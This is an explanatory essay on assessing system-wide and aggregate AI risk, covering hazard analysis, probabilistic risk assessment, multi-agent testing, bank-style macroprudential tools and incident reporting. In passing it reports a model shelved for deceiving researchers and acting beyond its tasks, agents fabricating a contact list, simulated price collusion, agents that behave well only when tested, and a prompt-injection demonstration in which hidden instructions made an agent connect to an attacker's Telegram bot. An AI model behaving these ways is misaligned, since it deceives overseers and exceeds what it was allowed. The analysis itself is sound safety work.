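Several people at Boeing and the FAA knew something about MCAS, but the review gave nobody a full view of it. JATR could not identify an independent safety group at Boeing that coordinated the work, because each team assessed the safety of the system it designed. Boeing relied heavily on its test pilots to judge how the systems worked together, but the pilots had the same scattered information. JATR recommended a safety team independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design.

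OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers noticed something was wrong but had no measurement to support their impression. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is not a precise measurement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

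These changes give someone the power to stop a model because of how it behaves, but they don't make anyone responsible for adding up the effects of successive models, or of one model across all the products that use it. A developer could assign that task to a named person who receives the results of every review and usage figures, though that person would still see only one company's share of the total.

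### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, a policy review did stop a major product. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

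OpenAI probably gave up something by shelving the model, since it expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. The decision is evidence against the view that internal reviews are only for show, and it fits the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode. In early 2025, the company used its tests for deception mainly to track progress and seldom to block a release. By September 2026, deception was among the reported reasons for shelving a model. The published reports do not establish that the GPT-4o episode led to this change, and one cancelled release cannot show how many faults other reviews have missed.

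A release review is well suited to catching faults like the one in GPT-6.1 Astra. The misbehaviour appeared in a single model, during tests the company already knew how to run, and it was serious enough to matter however few people used the product. A review with a test for sycophancy could probably have caught the GPT-4o update too, because that model flattered people in individual conversations. A slight influence on decisions people make months later would be much harder to find in a release review, even if the reviewers were just as willing to cancel the release.

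## How can a whole system be assessed before deployment?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing a single model. Assessing a whole system requires studying the model together with the software, people, institutions and other AI systems around it. Suppose a government agency wants an AI agent to approve, refuse and suspend benefit claims, and the agent has passed its tests for accuracy and bias. The agency could look for dangers those tests miss using several methods, some of which are desk exercises and others of which require running the system.

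### Mapping who controls what

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could come to cause harm. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson published a handbook on it with John Thomas in 2018. They treat safety as a problem of control. Harm occurs when nobody enforces a limit that would have prevented it, whether or not any part has broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four steps, which the benefits agency could follow like this:

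1. **Define the losses.** Analysts establish which outcomes the people with a stake in the system cannot accept, such as eligible people going without money. They then name the *hazards*, conditions that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the agency has stopped paying somebody who is eligible.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Ministers set the rules, managers set targets, and the AI agent instructs the payment system. Caseworkers can overrule the agent, claimants can appeal to a tribunal, and the vendor can update the model.
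3. **List the unsafe control actions.** Analysts take every command in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it, or its absence, would create a hazard.
4. **Derive loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why somebody would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect.

In the third step, analysts check each command in four ways. For the agent's command to suspend a payment, the results might be:

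| What could be wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A fraudulent claim continues for months |
| The agent gives it when it causes harm | An eligible person loses their income |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent suspends the payment before the claimant can answer a query |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The suspension continues after the claimant has proved eligibility |

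A scenario for the second row could begin with a payroll company that sends two months' wages in one file. The agent concludes that the claimant's income has doubled and suspends the payment. It reports high confidence, and caseworkers check only low-confidence cases, so none of them checks this one. The claimant's appeal to the tribunal takes four months. Meanwhile, managers see few successful appeals and conclude that the agent is accurate. Everyone has followed the procedure. To prevent this, the agency could require a caseworker to contact the claimant before any suspension, and give managers a weekly count of suspensions for each payroll company.

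STPA produces a list of such scenarios and safety requirements, each linked to the loss it concerns. The strongest evidence Mylius cites for its value is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to the published account, they found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done earlier. That is a good result for a modest effort, but the estimate relies on hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote both the account and the handbook.

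Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI. Rismani and colleagues used it on systems with narrow tasks, and Ayvali used it on the process of developing AI. Mylius applied it to the safeguards around an AI company's internal research agent and found organisational causes of failure, such as commercial pressure that leads staff to delay a shutdown.

Mylius did not run a second method on the same case, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The study therefore suggests that STPA can find problems that unstructured discussion misses, but it does not show that STPA is better than alternatives such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part could fail. Mylius found that AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of finding hazards, so almost any structured search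 might be an improvement for those developers.

Where analysts draw the system's boundary limits what an STPA can find. If a housing office automatically stops rent support whenever a benefit stops, analysts who diagram only the benefits agency will miss the resulting evictions. STPA is also less suited to systems with no direct connection, because it traces commands and feedback. Ten employers that use similar hiring models do not give one another commands, so an analyst could overlook that they reject the same applicants unless the diagram included a common vendor or a labour regulator.

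Analysts can draw a wider diagram, at least after an accident. Mylius notes that investigators have used a related method, based on the same kind of diagram, to study the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2008 financial crisis. But STPA gives no probabilities, so an agency with 200 scenarios still has to decide which ones to address first.

### Estimating how likely each chain is

*Probabilistic risk assessment* adds those estimates. It gained prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) designed a version for general-purpose AI systems.

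Assessors start with a description of the system and its safeguards, any test results, and their own expertise. They work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of sensitive fields, its tools and access, and the areas of life it affects. For each item, they imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach if everything else stayed the same, and consider what harm would become possible. They look both for harmful things the system might do well and for useful things it might do badly. They can also examine pairs of items for dangers that neither creates alone.

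The assessors then trace a chain of causes from a property of the system to a harm in society. They rate the harm's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, which runs from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. They then use a standard table to convert each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate the likelihood of a whole chain, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have occurred. For the benefits agent, they might estimate these probabilities for the coming year:

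- A payroll company changes its files in a way that the agent misreads: 30%.
- The agency's checks then miss the error for a month: 10%.
- The suspensions then cause at least 1,000 evictions: 3%.

The product is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could lie anywhere between about one in 30,000 and one in 41. Breaking a scenario into steps makes each judgement easier to examine, but errors in several steps can multiply.

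Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands partly to avoid false precision. Assessors also have to write down their evidence and assumptions, and team members compare their reasoning when their estimates differ widely. This helps an outsider see where an estimate came from and challenge it. But traditional assessments usually draw on records of past failures, which a new AI system may not have, and these steps cannot supply that missing data.

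Test results provide only part of the evidence needed to assess a whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can use that figure as evidence for one step in a chain of events leading to harm, but it doesn't show how often real attackers will try or how skilled they will be.

Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and records uncertainty. Their approval is evidence that the method is useful for organising an assessment, but to find out whether its estimates are accurate, researchers would have to compare many of them with what later happened. The accompanying spreadsheet was still an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared.

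The tool's report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding the scenarios together. This keeps a grave danger from being averaged away, but it can hide the accumulated harm from many smaller ones. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. If all 100 are equally severe, the report card gives them the same headline level as a single one. A second output counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

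### Testing agents together, in stages

Suppose the benefits agency divides the work among several agents. One reads documents, another checks income, a third decides and a fourth writes to the claimant. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, described six ways a group of agents within one organisation can fail and suggested how to look for each.

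| Failure | What happens | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | Agents build on one agent's mistake | Insert a single wrong figure and measure the final damage |
| Poor communication | Agents understand a message differently | Search their messages for ambiguous terms and ignored requests |
| Monoculture | Similar agents share a blind spot | Give them all the same unfamiliar cases and compare their errors |
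| Conformity | Agents adopt a group's wrong answer | Check whether they change their answers after seeing those of others |
| Poor models of other agents | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | Withhold a crucial fact from some agents |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense | Give them conflicting goals |

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing that allow more potential harm only as evidence accumulates. An organisation starts with simplified simulations, moves to realistic tests in an isolated environment, runs a limited pilot with real users, and finally deploys the system fully while monitoring it. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the organisation should find out why before it continues.

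A pilot can still make a system look safer than it is, because people usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the final system and may correct problems that would later go unnoticed. The benefits agency could reduce this risk by giving caseworkers their normal workload towards the end of the pilot, while a separate team checks every suspension before it takes effect.

The 2025 report also suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of ten, a simulated failure rate of 0.1% becomes a planning assumption of 1%. The choice of factor is a judgement, and multiplying doesn't help if the simulation produced no failures, since ten times zero is zero. A more cautious agency could apply the factor to the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out. By the rule of three,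 300 independent runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%, so a factor of ten would give a planning assumption of 10%.

The two Gradient Institute reports are guidance based on research and on discussions with practitioners. Neither tests whether organisations that follow the advice have fewer accidents. There is better evidence that the failures occur. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cemri and colleagues which found that about a third of failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination between them.

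In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. To find this kind of failure, a tester would have to let agents share files for several days.

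### What simulations can predict

In a multi-agent simulation, real AI agents act in an artificial environment. The testers need the agents exactly as the organisation intends to deploy them, together with a model of the environment, the tools and the safeguards. They run the simulation many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They change one condition at a time, and can also make a tool fail or add a hostile agent. The runs produce a record of what the agents did and how often each kind of failure occurred.

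Piatti and colleagues used this method in GovSim, a test in which a group of language models shares a renewable resource that can run out. The scenarios involve fishing, grazing and pollution. Reid and colleagues report that models with neutral instructions quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably.

A test of one agent would not reveal that several agents together can exhaust a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish that remain after each month's catch double in number, up to that limit. One agent could take 12 tonnes a month forever. Five agents that each take 12 tonnes would leave 40 tonnes after the first month's catch and 20 after the second, and would catch the last fish in the third month. If each agent took 10 tonnes instead, the stock would return to 100 tonnes every month.

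The result does not show that agents will always exhaust what they share. The 2026 report notes that people have preserved common resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. A simulation could test whether these measures also work for agents. In the benefits agency, the shared resource might be caseworkers' time. Each agent could sensibly refer its doubtful cases to caseworkers, but together the agents might refer more cases than the caseworkers can read.

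Other simulations model markets. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which agents acting for customers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and complete sales. It uses invented customers and businesses to measure the gains from trade and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Such an environment can reveal problems like the price-fixing in Anthropic's simulated market.

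Some evidence suggests that collusion like that seen in simulations also occurs in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. This makes the simulations more credible as warnings. But the petrol stations did not use language models, so the study does not establish how often, or by how much, agents like Anthropic's would raise prices in practice.

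Several differences between a simulation and real use can make its results misleading:

- **Length.** A short run can miss problems that develop slowly. According to research by Yang and colleagues that the 2026 report cites, models become much worse at withholding confidential information over long conversations.
- **Wording.** A small change to an agent's instructions can change how the whole group behaves, so testers should try several versions.
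- **Concealment.** An agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently when its incentives change.
- **Age.** A booking agent tested alongside a handful of others may compete with dozens six months later, and those agents may have adapted to its behaviour.

For these reasons, a simulation is usually more trustworthy for comparing two designs than for forecasting a failure rate. The benefits agency could run the same 10,000 invented claims with and without a human check before each suspension. If the check prevented most wrongful suspensions under many conditions, the agency would have a good reason to adopt it, even if the real number of errors turned out to be quite different from the simulated number.

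### Listing everything the agents can reach

The closure calculation in Spera's theorem can also serve as an audit. The auditor lists the agents' capabilities and the rules for combining them, and a computer works out which forbidden outcomes the agents can reach.

Suppose the agent that writes to claimants can also update their bank details, while another agent can approve payments. The audit applies a rule that anyone who can do both can divert money to a new account, so it would list this outcome before it happened. A simulation might run thousands of times without producing it. The auditor could also add a proposed tool to the audit and see what new outcomes it would make possible.

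An outcome on the list deserves attention if the rules that lead to it are correct. An empty list is much weaker evidence, because the auditor may have left out a rule. With 50 capabilities, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The computer can do the calculation easily, but somebody has to know which combinations are dangerous. STPA could help by supplying loss scenarios that the auditor turns into rules.

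The list of capabilities can also change after the audit. In a demonstration described by Reid and colleagues, the security company Zenity Labs hid instructions in material that an agent read. The agent then set up a new connection to the messaging service Telegram and accepted messages from a bot that the attackers controlled. An audit of the original tools would then have been out of date, unless it had listed the ability to create new connections.

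Closure can show that an outcome such as a wrongful suspension is possible, but not whether it will happen ten times or 10,000 times, or whether every case will occur on the same day.

### Comparing the methods

The methods have different strengths for the four routes from compliant parts to a harmful total.

| Method | Accumulation | Correlated failure | Combination | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
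| STPA | Finds causes but does not count cases | Finds it if the shared cause is in the diagram | Strong | Strong for commands and feedback, weaker for large crowds of agents |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Can estimate it, but the headline does not add up scenarios | Possible if assessors know about the shared cause | Examines pairs of properties | Can describe how harm spreads, with very uncertain numbers |
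| Simulation | Good for shared resources, poor for rare failures | Strong if it includes the actual models | Finds only what happens to occur | Strongest |
| Closure audit | None | None | Strongest if the rules are complete | Little, since it ignores how agents adapt |
| Pilot | Useful if testers can scale up the results | Finds shared errors among the systems in the pilot | Finds some that testers missed | Realistic, but limited in size |

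These ratings are judgements based on how each method works. Comparing the methods directly would require several teams to assess the same system, each with a different method, and then, once the system was in use, to check which dangers each team had found.

The agency would do best to combine the methods, since one can cover gaps in another. It could use STPA to find the important scenarios and a closure audit to check its agents' tools. It could then simulate the scenarios that depend on how agents respond to one another, and use the results to improve its rough estimates of likelihood. The pilot would come last because mistakes in it can hurt real people.

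Cost will limit how much of this an organisation does. Google's pilot of STPA needed only two part-time engineers, but simulation becomes expensive with many agents and repeated runs. A small firm with one narrowly limited agent could reasonably stop after a short hazard analysis and a pilot. An agency that controls the income of a million people has less justification for stopping there.

### Where a single organisation's view ends

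Gradient Institute's 2026 report was the first publication of the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*. The report offers a way to decide who can carry out each test and safeguard, which the other methods mostly lack. It distinguishes three settings by how much common authority exists over the agents.

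| Setting | What testers can assess | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The whole group, in the form in which it will be used | Fixed forms for messages, a check of the final result against the original task, different models, automatic shutdown of helper agents |
| Several organisations share rules | The whole group, if all of them take part in joint tests | Usage quotas, shared incident reports, delays before transactions, automatic pauses when many agents act alike |
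| Agents meet on the open internet | Mainly one's own agent, against invented opponents | Few tools, narrow tasks, and distrust of every unknown agent |

The benefits agency belongs in the first row only while no outside agents take part. If claimants start using their own AI agents to fill in forms and file appeals, the agency's agents will be dealing with systems it has never tested. The agency can build stand-ins to test with, but the results will depend on how well it guesses the real agents' behaviour. On the open internet, it may be hard even to count the participants. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people.

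A single developer can map its own organisation, list its agents' tools, simulate its agents and run a pilot, but it cannot measure aggregate risk across a market from its own records. It would need to know how many decisions all the systems in the market make in total to assess accumulation, other firms' results on the same cases to assess correlated failure, and those firms' agents, or good copies of them, to assess interaction. It would also learn much from other firms' failures and near misses, but companies seldom publish these because they fear harm to their reputations.

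Firms can sometimes run joint tests without revealing their most sensitive data. In a 2025 trial organised by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Employers could do something similar with their hiring models. An independent body could send each employer the same 10,000 invented applications, collect the decisions, and publish only the share of applicants whom every model rejected. No employer would see another's model, and the test could take place before any employer used a new model.

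Such a test would be most informative if the largest employers and vendors took part, but some might refuse. A public authority with the power to do so could require them to take part, as financial supervisors do when they run stress tests across a whole sector.

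## How can authorities detect and limit risk that builds up across firms?

Bank supervisors have worked on this problem longer than most other regulators. Until the 2008 crisis, they mostly checked whether each bank was sound, which is called *microprudential* regulation. They have since added *macroprudential* regulation, which aims to keep the whole banking system stable. Central banks now use macroprudential tools to study AI in finance, and a recent proposal would apply similar tools to AI developers.

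### Two banks and two assets

A bank that spreads its investments becomes safer, but if all banks spread theirs the same way, they can become more likely to fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues analysed this problem in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011).

Two banks each invest £100 million, and each fails if it loses more than £25 million. They can buy two assets whose losses are independent. In any year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%.

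If each bank buys a different asset, a fall of either 40% or 80% ruins the bank that holds it. Each bank therefore has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If both banks instead buy half of each asset, a 40% fall in one asset costs each bank only £20 million, which it can survive. A bank then fails only if at least one asset loses 80% (a 1.99% chance) or both lose 40% (0.81%). But the banks now have identical investments, so they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

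| Investments | One given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A supervisor who examined either bank alone would welcome the change, since that bank's risk has fallen by almost three-quarters. But a joint failure is worse for the public than a single one, because neither bank can take over the other's customers. With these figures, the change leaves the public worse off if a joint failure does more than ten times as much harm as a single one.

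Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. This is easier when there are many assets to choose from, because each bank can hold several without copying the others.

### When everyone follows the same risk rule

Uniform rules can also make firms behave alike. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) gave this warning about planned international rules that relied on statistical models of risk. Such models treat price movements as something banks observe but do not cause.

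Suppose a rule limits a bank's loss on a bad day to £10 million. If the bank's model estimates that prices fall 5% on a bad day, the bank can hold £200 million of shares. After a turbulent month, the model may raise that estimate to 10%, so the bank has to sell half its shares. One bank's sale hardly affects the market, but if all banks use similar models, they all sell at once and prices fall further. The models then estimate larger losses, and the banks have to sell more. Every bank complies with the rule throughout. Danielsson and colleagues concluded that such rules could destabilise markets and even cause crashes that would not otherwise happen.

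### Tools for the whole sector

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank would survive a given shock. In the Bank of England's *system-wide exploratory scenario*, banks, insurers and funds also say how they would react, learn how others have reacted, and respond again. Such an exercise could reveal a danger like the one at Long-Term Capital Management, where precautions that made sense for each trading partner would together have harmed them all.

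More than 40 firms are taking part in the current exercise on private markets. According to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), they have to imagine that share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%. The exercise is only the second of its kind in Britain.

A *countercyclical buffer* is extra capital that banks build up when risks are growing. Authorities can lower the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept the British buffer at 2% in July. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted British assets therefore needs £2 billion of extra capital.

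Authorities also place stricter duties on *systemically important* firms, whose failure would endanger others. These firms must hold more capital and plan how they could fail without bringing down the system.

### The Bank of England and AI in 2026

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

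Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that accusation on April 1. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit to a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and adding AI to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. It was also working with foreign central banks to simulate *herding*, in which many traders make the same move at once. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the simulations would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off.

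The simulations are part of a project with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare investment portfolios run by language models with portfolios run by fixed rules. They want to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more alike. The partners had published no results by early December.

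In an earlier experiment, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of people. The preliminary results, reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give some reason for optimism because they suggest that the models herded less. But herding in these studies means copying other investors instead of trusting one's own information. Agents running on the same model could sell at the same moment without copying anyone, because they interpret the same news in the same way. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern in November about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

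In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that authorities should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm uses them well. Breeden's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. AI is finding many software flaws that firms need to repair quickly, and a repair can cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Breeden therefore wanted authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before. One option is a system that lets one bank perform another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do in wartime. This would help only if the bank taking over were still working.

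Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. In a contribution to a European Central Bank forum, Adrian (2026) cautioned that these tools may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where trading does not pass through one exchange.

By November the Bank of England was more worried. It warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that shared technologies and providers were connecting financial firms more closely, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee concluded that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent worked as intended.

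The committee still considers agent use limited in the most important financial functions. In an October survey, 46% of firms that answered in full had deployed agents that can act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures do not show how much money the agents control or how many run on the same model, which an authority would need to know to estimate the risk of herding.

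The Bank's various exercises cover different parts of the problem.

| Exercise | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Effects of AI investment and adoption on the economy and markets | Under way |
| Project Logos | Similar decisions by AI portfolio managers | Under way, no results |
| 2026 operational stress test | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Findings due in summer 2027 |
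| 2027 operational stress test | Disruption involving frontier AI | Planned |
| Next system-wide scenario | AI is one option | Undecided in October |

The 2027 test only partly answers Parliament's call. It will examine how firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Parliament had asked about market shocks, which a system-wide scenario would test better. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI as the subject of the next system-wide scenario but had not made a decision.

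Firms take part in the operational tests voluntarily, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The most recent published findings come from the 2024 test, which concerned a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of transactions. Financial Institutions News reports that participants modelled and responded to the attack well, but did not fully understand how its effects could destabilise the financial system. These firms were experienced and closely supervised, so there is little reason to expect companies in less regulated industries to understand their effect on the wider system any better.

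The Treasury Committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as *critical third parties* by the end of 2026. Regulators could then oversee the services that these companies provide to banks, which would address the banks' shared dependence on them at its source. But the Treasury had not designated any companies by April.

### A buffer for AI developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes applying the banking tools to AI developers through a reporting network and a set of safety buffers. The proposal covers the systems that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

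In the network, developers, researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists and looks for patterns across companies. For example, if the same technique for bypassing safeguards works on two companies' models within a short period, the coordinator can warn other companies.

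The buffers are restrictions and extra safety work that increase with a system's potential to do harm. Mehta measures that potential by multiplying three factors:

exposure = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used in training. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Mehta works through the example of a hypothetical model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The model has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy score is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but some of its output feeds into other software, so its reach score is 0.15. Its exposure is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25.

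Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, the true values could be as high as 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The coordinator uses these upper values, which give an exposure of 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the model is in that tier only because of the uncertainty, which would give developers a reason to disclose more.

Two other measures affect the buffer. The first counts hours of expert testing but gives less weight to hours from testers who depend on the developer or have limited access. Mehta's hypothetical model received 1,680 hours of testing, which count as only 588 of the 1,000 required. The second measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the model from most of the network, stop its output from reaching other software,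 add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative, and nobody has calibrated the measures against actual harm. The formula also does not estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, only how far damage could spread if something went wrong.

More importantly for aggregate risk, each measure describes a single model. Mehta relies on adding the results across companies and on the coordinator's search for patterns. But the exposures of two models add up to the same total whether the models fail independently or share a hidden flaw.

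The reach factor causes another problem because it compares each model with the most widely deployed one. If that model's deployment doubled, the reach factor of Mehta's invented model would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 and its exposure would halve, even though the invented model had not changed. If every model's deployment doubled, the total would stay the same. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but a fixed baseline would be better for detecting a gradual build-up.

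This weakness also affects Mehta's version of the countercyclical buffer. Requirements would tighten when total exposure at the leading developers rose quickly, and relax when progress slowed. The index also uses capability tests and benchmark results, so it would probably detect a sudden advance in model capabilities. But it could easily miss a period when many more companies came to depend on models that had changed little.

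A model with no outside connections would have a reach of zero and therefore no exposure. Mehta sets a minimum value for highly capable models because reach can grow quickly. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this choice, since the agents responsible were supposed to have no internet access.

The coordinator might also misuse its position, for instance by using safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. Mehta suggests outside oversight, legal limits on how the coordinator may use the data, and a rule that the scheme expires unless lawmakers renew it. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because the two US agencies Mehta has in mind cannot currently compel anyone to report.

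### When monitoring comes too late

Detecting a problem helps only if someone can still act on it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and their paper is preliminary.

Suppose 10,000 agents can each delete a customer's only copy of some records, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing so by mistake. One such deletion will occur about every 100 days. A monitor that detects every deletion within a second does not change this rate. Revoking this permission for 9,000 of the agents reduces the rate to about one deletion every 1,000 days.

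Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result under the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the irreversible action. They make a related assumption, which they call commit-exogeneity, that in effect the timing of such actions is independent of anything the monitoring system does. Their numerical examples are illustrative, and they describe calibration to real data as the central open problem.

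The assumptions are realistic for some actions, such as publishing a secret, but not for all. If a bank holds every large transfer for an hour, a reviewer has time to stop a bad one. Monitoring can also catch the early stages of an incident, as OpenAI's calculation about the Hugging Face breach suggests. Authorities can therefore use the result to sort risks by whether the action can be delayed. They can require a delay where one is possible and rely partly on monitoring, but for other actions they have to limit what agents can do.

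Nagaraj and Lee also recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model, because adding more agents does not reduce the effect of a fault they all share. They find that firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others. This finding supports a public rule, but a rule that only required several suppliers might achieve less than their theory suggests, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

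### Incidents that nobody has to report

Authorities also need to find out what has already gone wrong. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Article 73 similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

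California's law lets members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents, which helps when a developer has not noticed a problem or would prefer not to disclose it. But California's and New York's laws mainly cover catastrophic risk, so a large number of minor failures would usually go unreported.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 assume one system, one event and a simple chain of causes. As a result, they say, the draft misses harm that builds up over many events or arises between systems. They also object that users, researchers and civil society groups have no structured way to report incidents.

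One of their examples is the 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers split an attack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. They argue that no single task would clearly have counted as a reportable incident. Another is the German fuel market, where prices rose as pricing algorithms reacted to one another. A petrol station operator could hardly report this as an incident, because from the operator's point of view the software was working well.

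The hacking example is less convincing than the fuel example. Once investigators had connected the hackers' tasks, they could describe the campaign as one event with identifiable victims, and the Act's definition includes indirect harm. The fuel case never involves such an event, so even broad guidelines might not make it a reportable incident. The criticism is also based on the draft guidelines, so its strength depends on how much of their approach the final version keeps.

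Authorities could collect regular counts of minor failures as well as reports of serious ones. Suppose five developers each normally receive about 20 complaints a month about a certain kind of bad financial advice, and one month each receives 26. Any one developer would receive that many by chance about one month in nine, so none would have much reason to investigate. But an authority that received all five counts would see 130 complaints instead of the usual 100, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 400 months.

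This would work only if the developers defined the complaint the same way. A news story could also prompt more people to complain, so the authority would still need to investigate the cause of a sudden increase.

### What developers learn from total use

Developers can study how people use their products in aggregate, which incident reports do not show. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis, which no individual conversation could have revealed.

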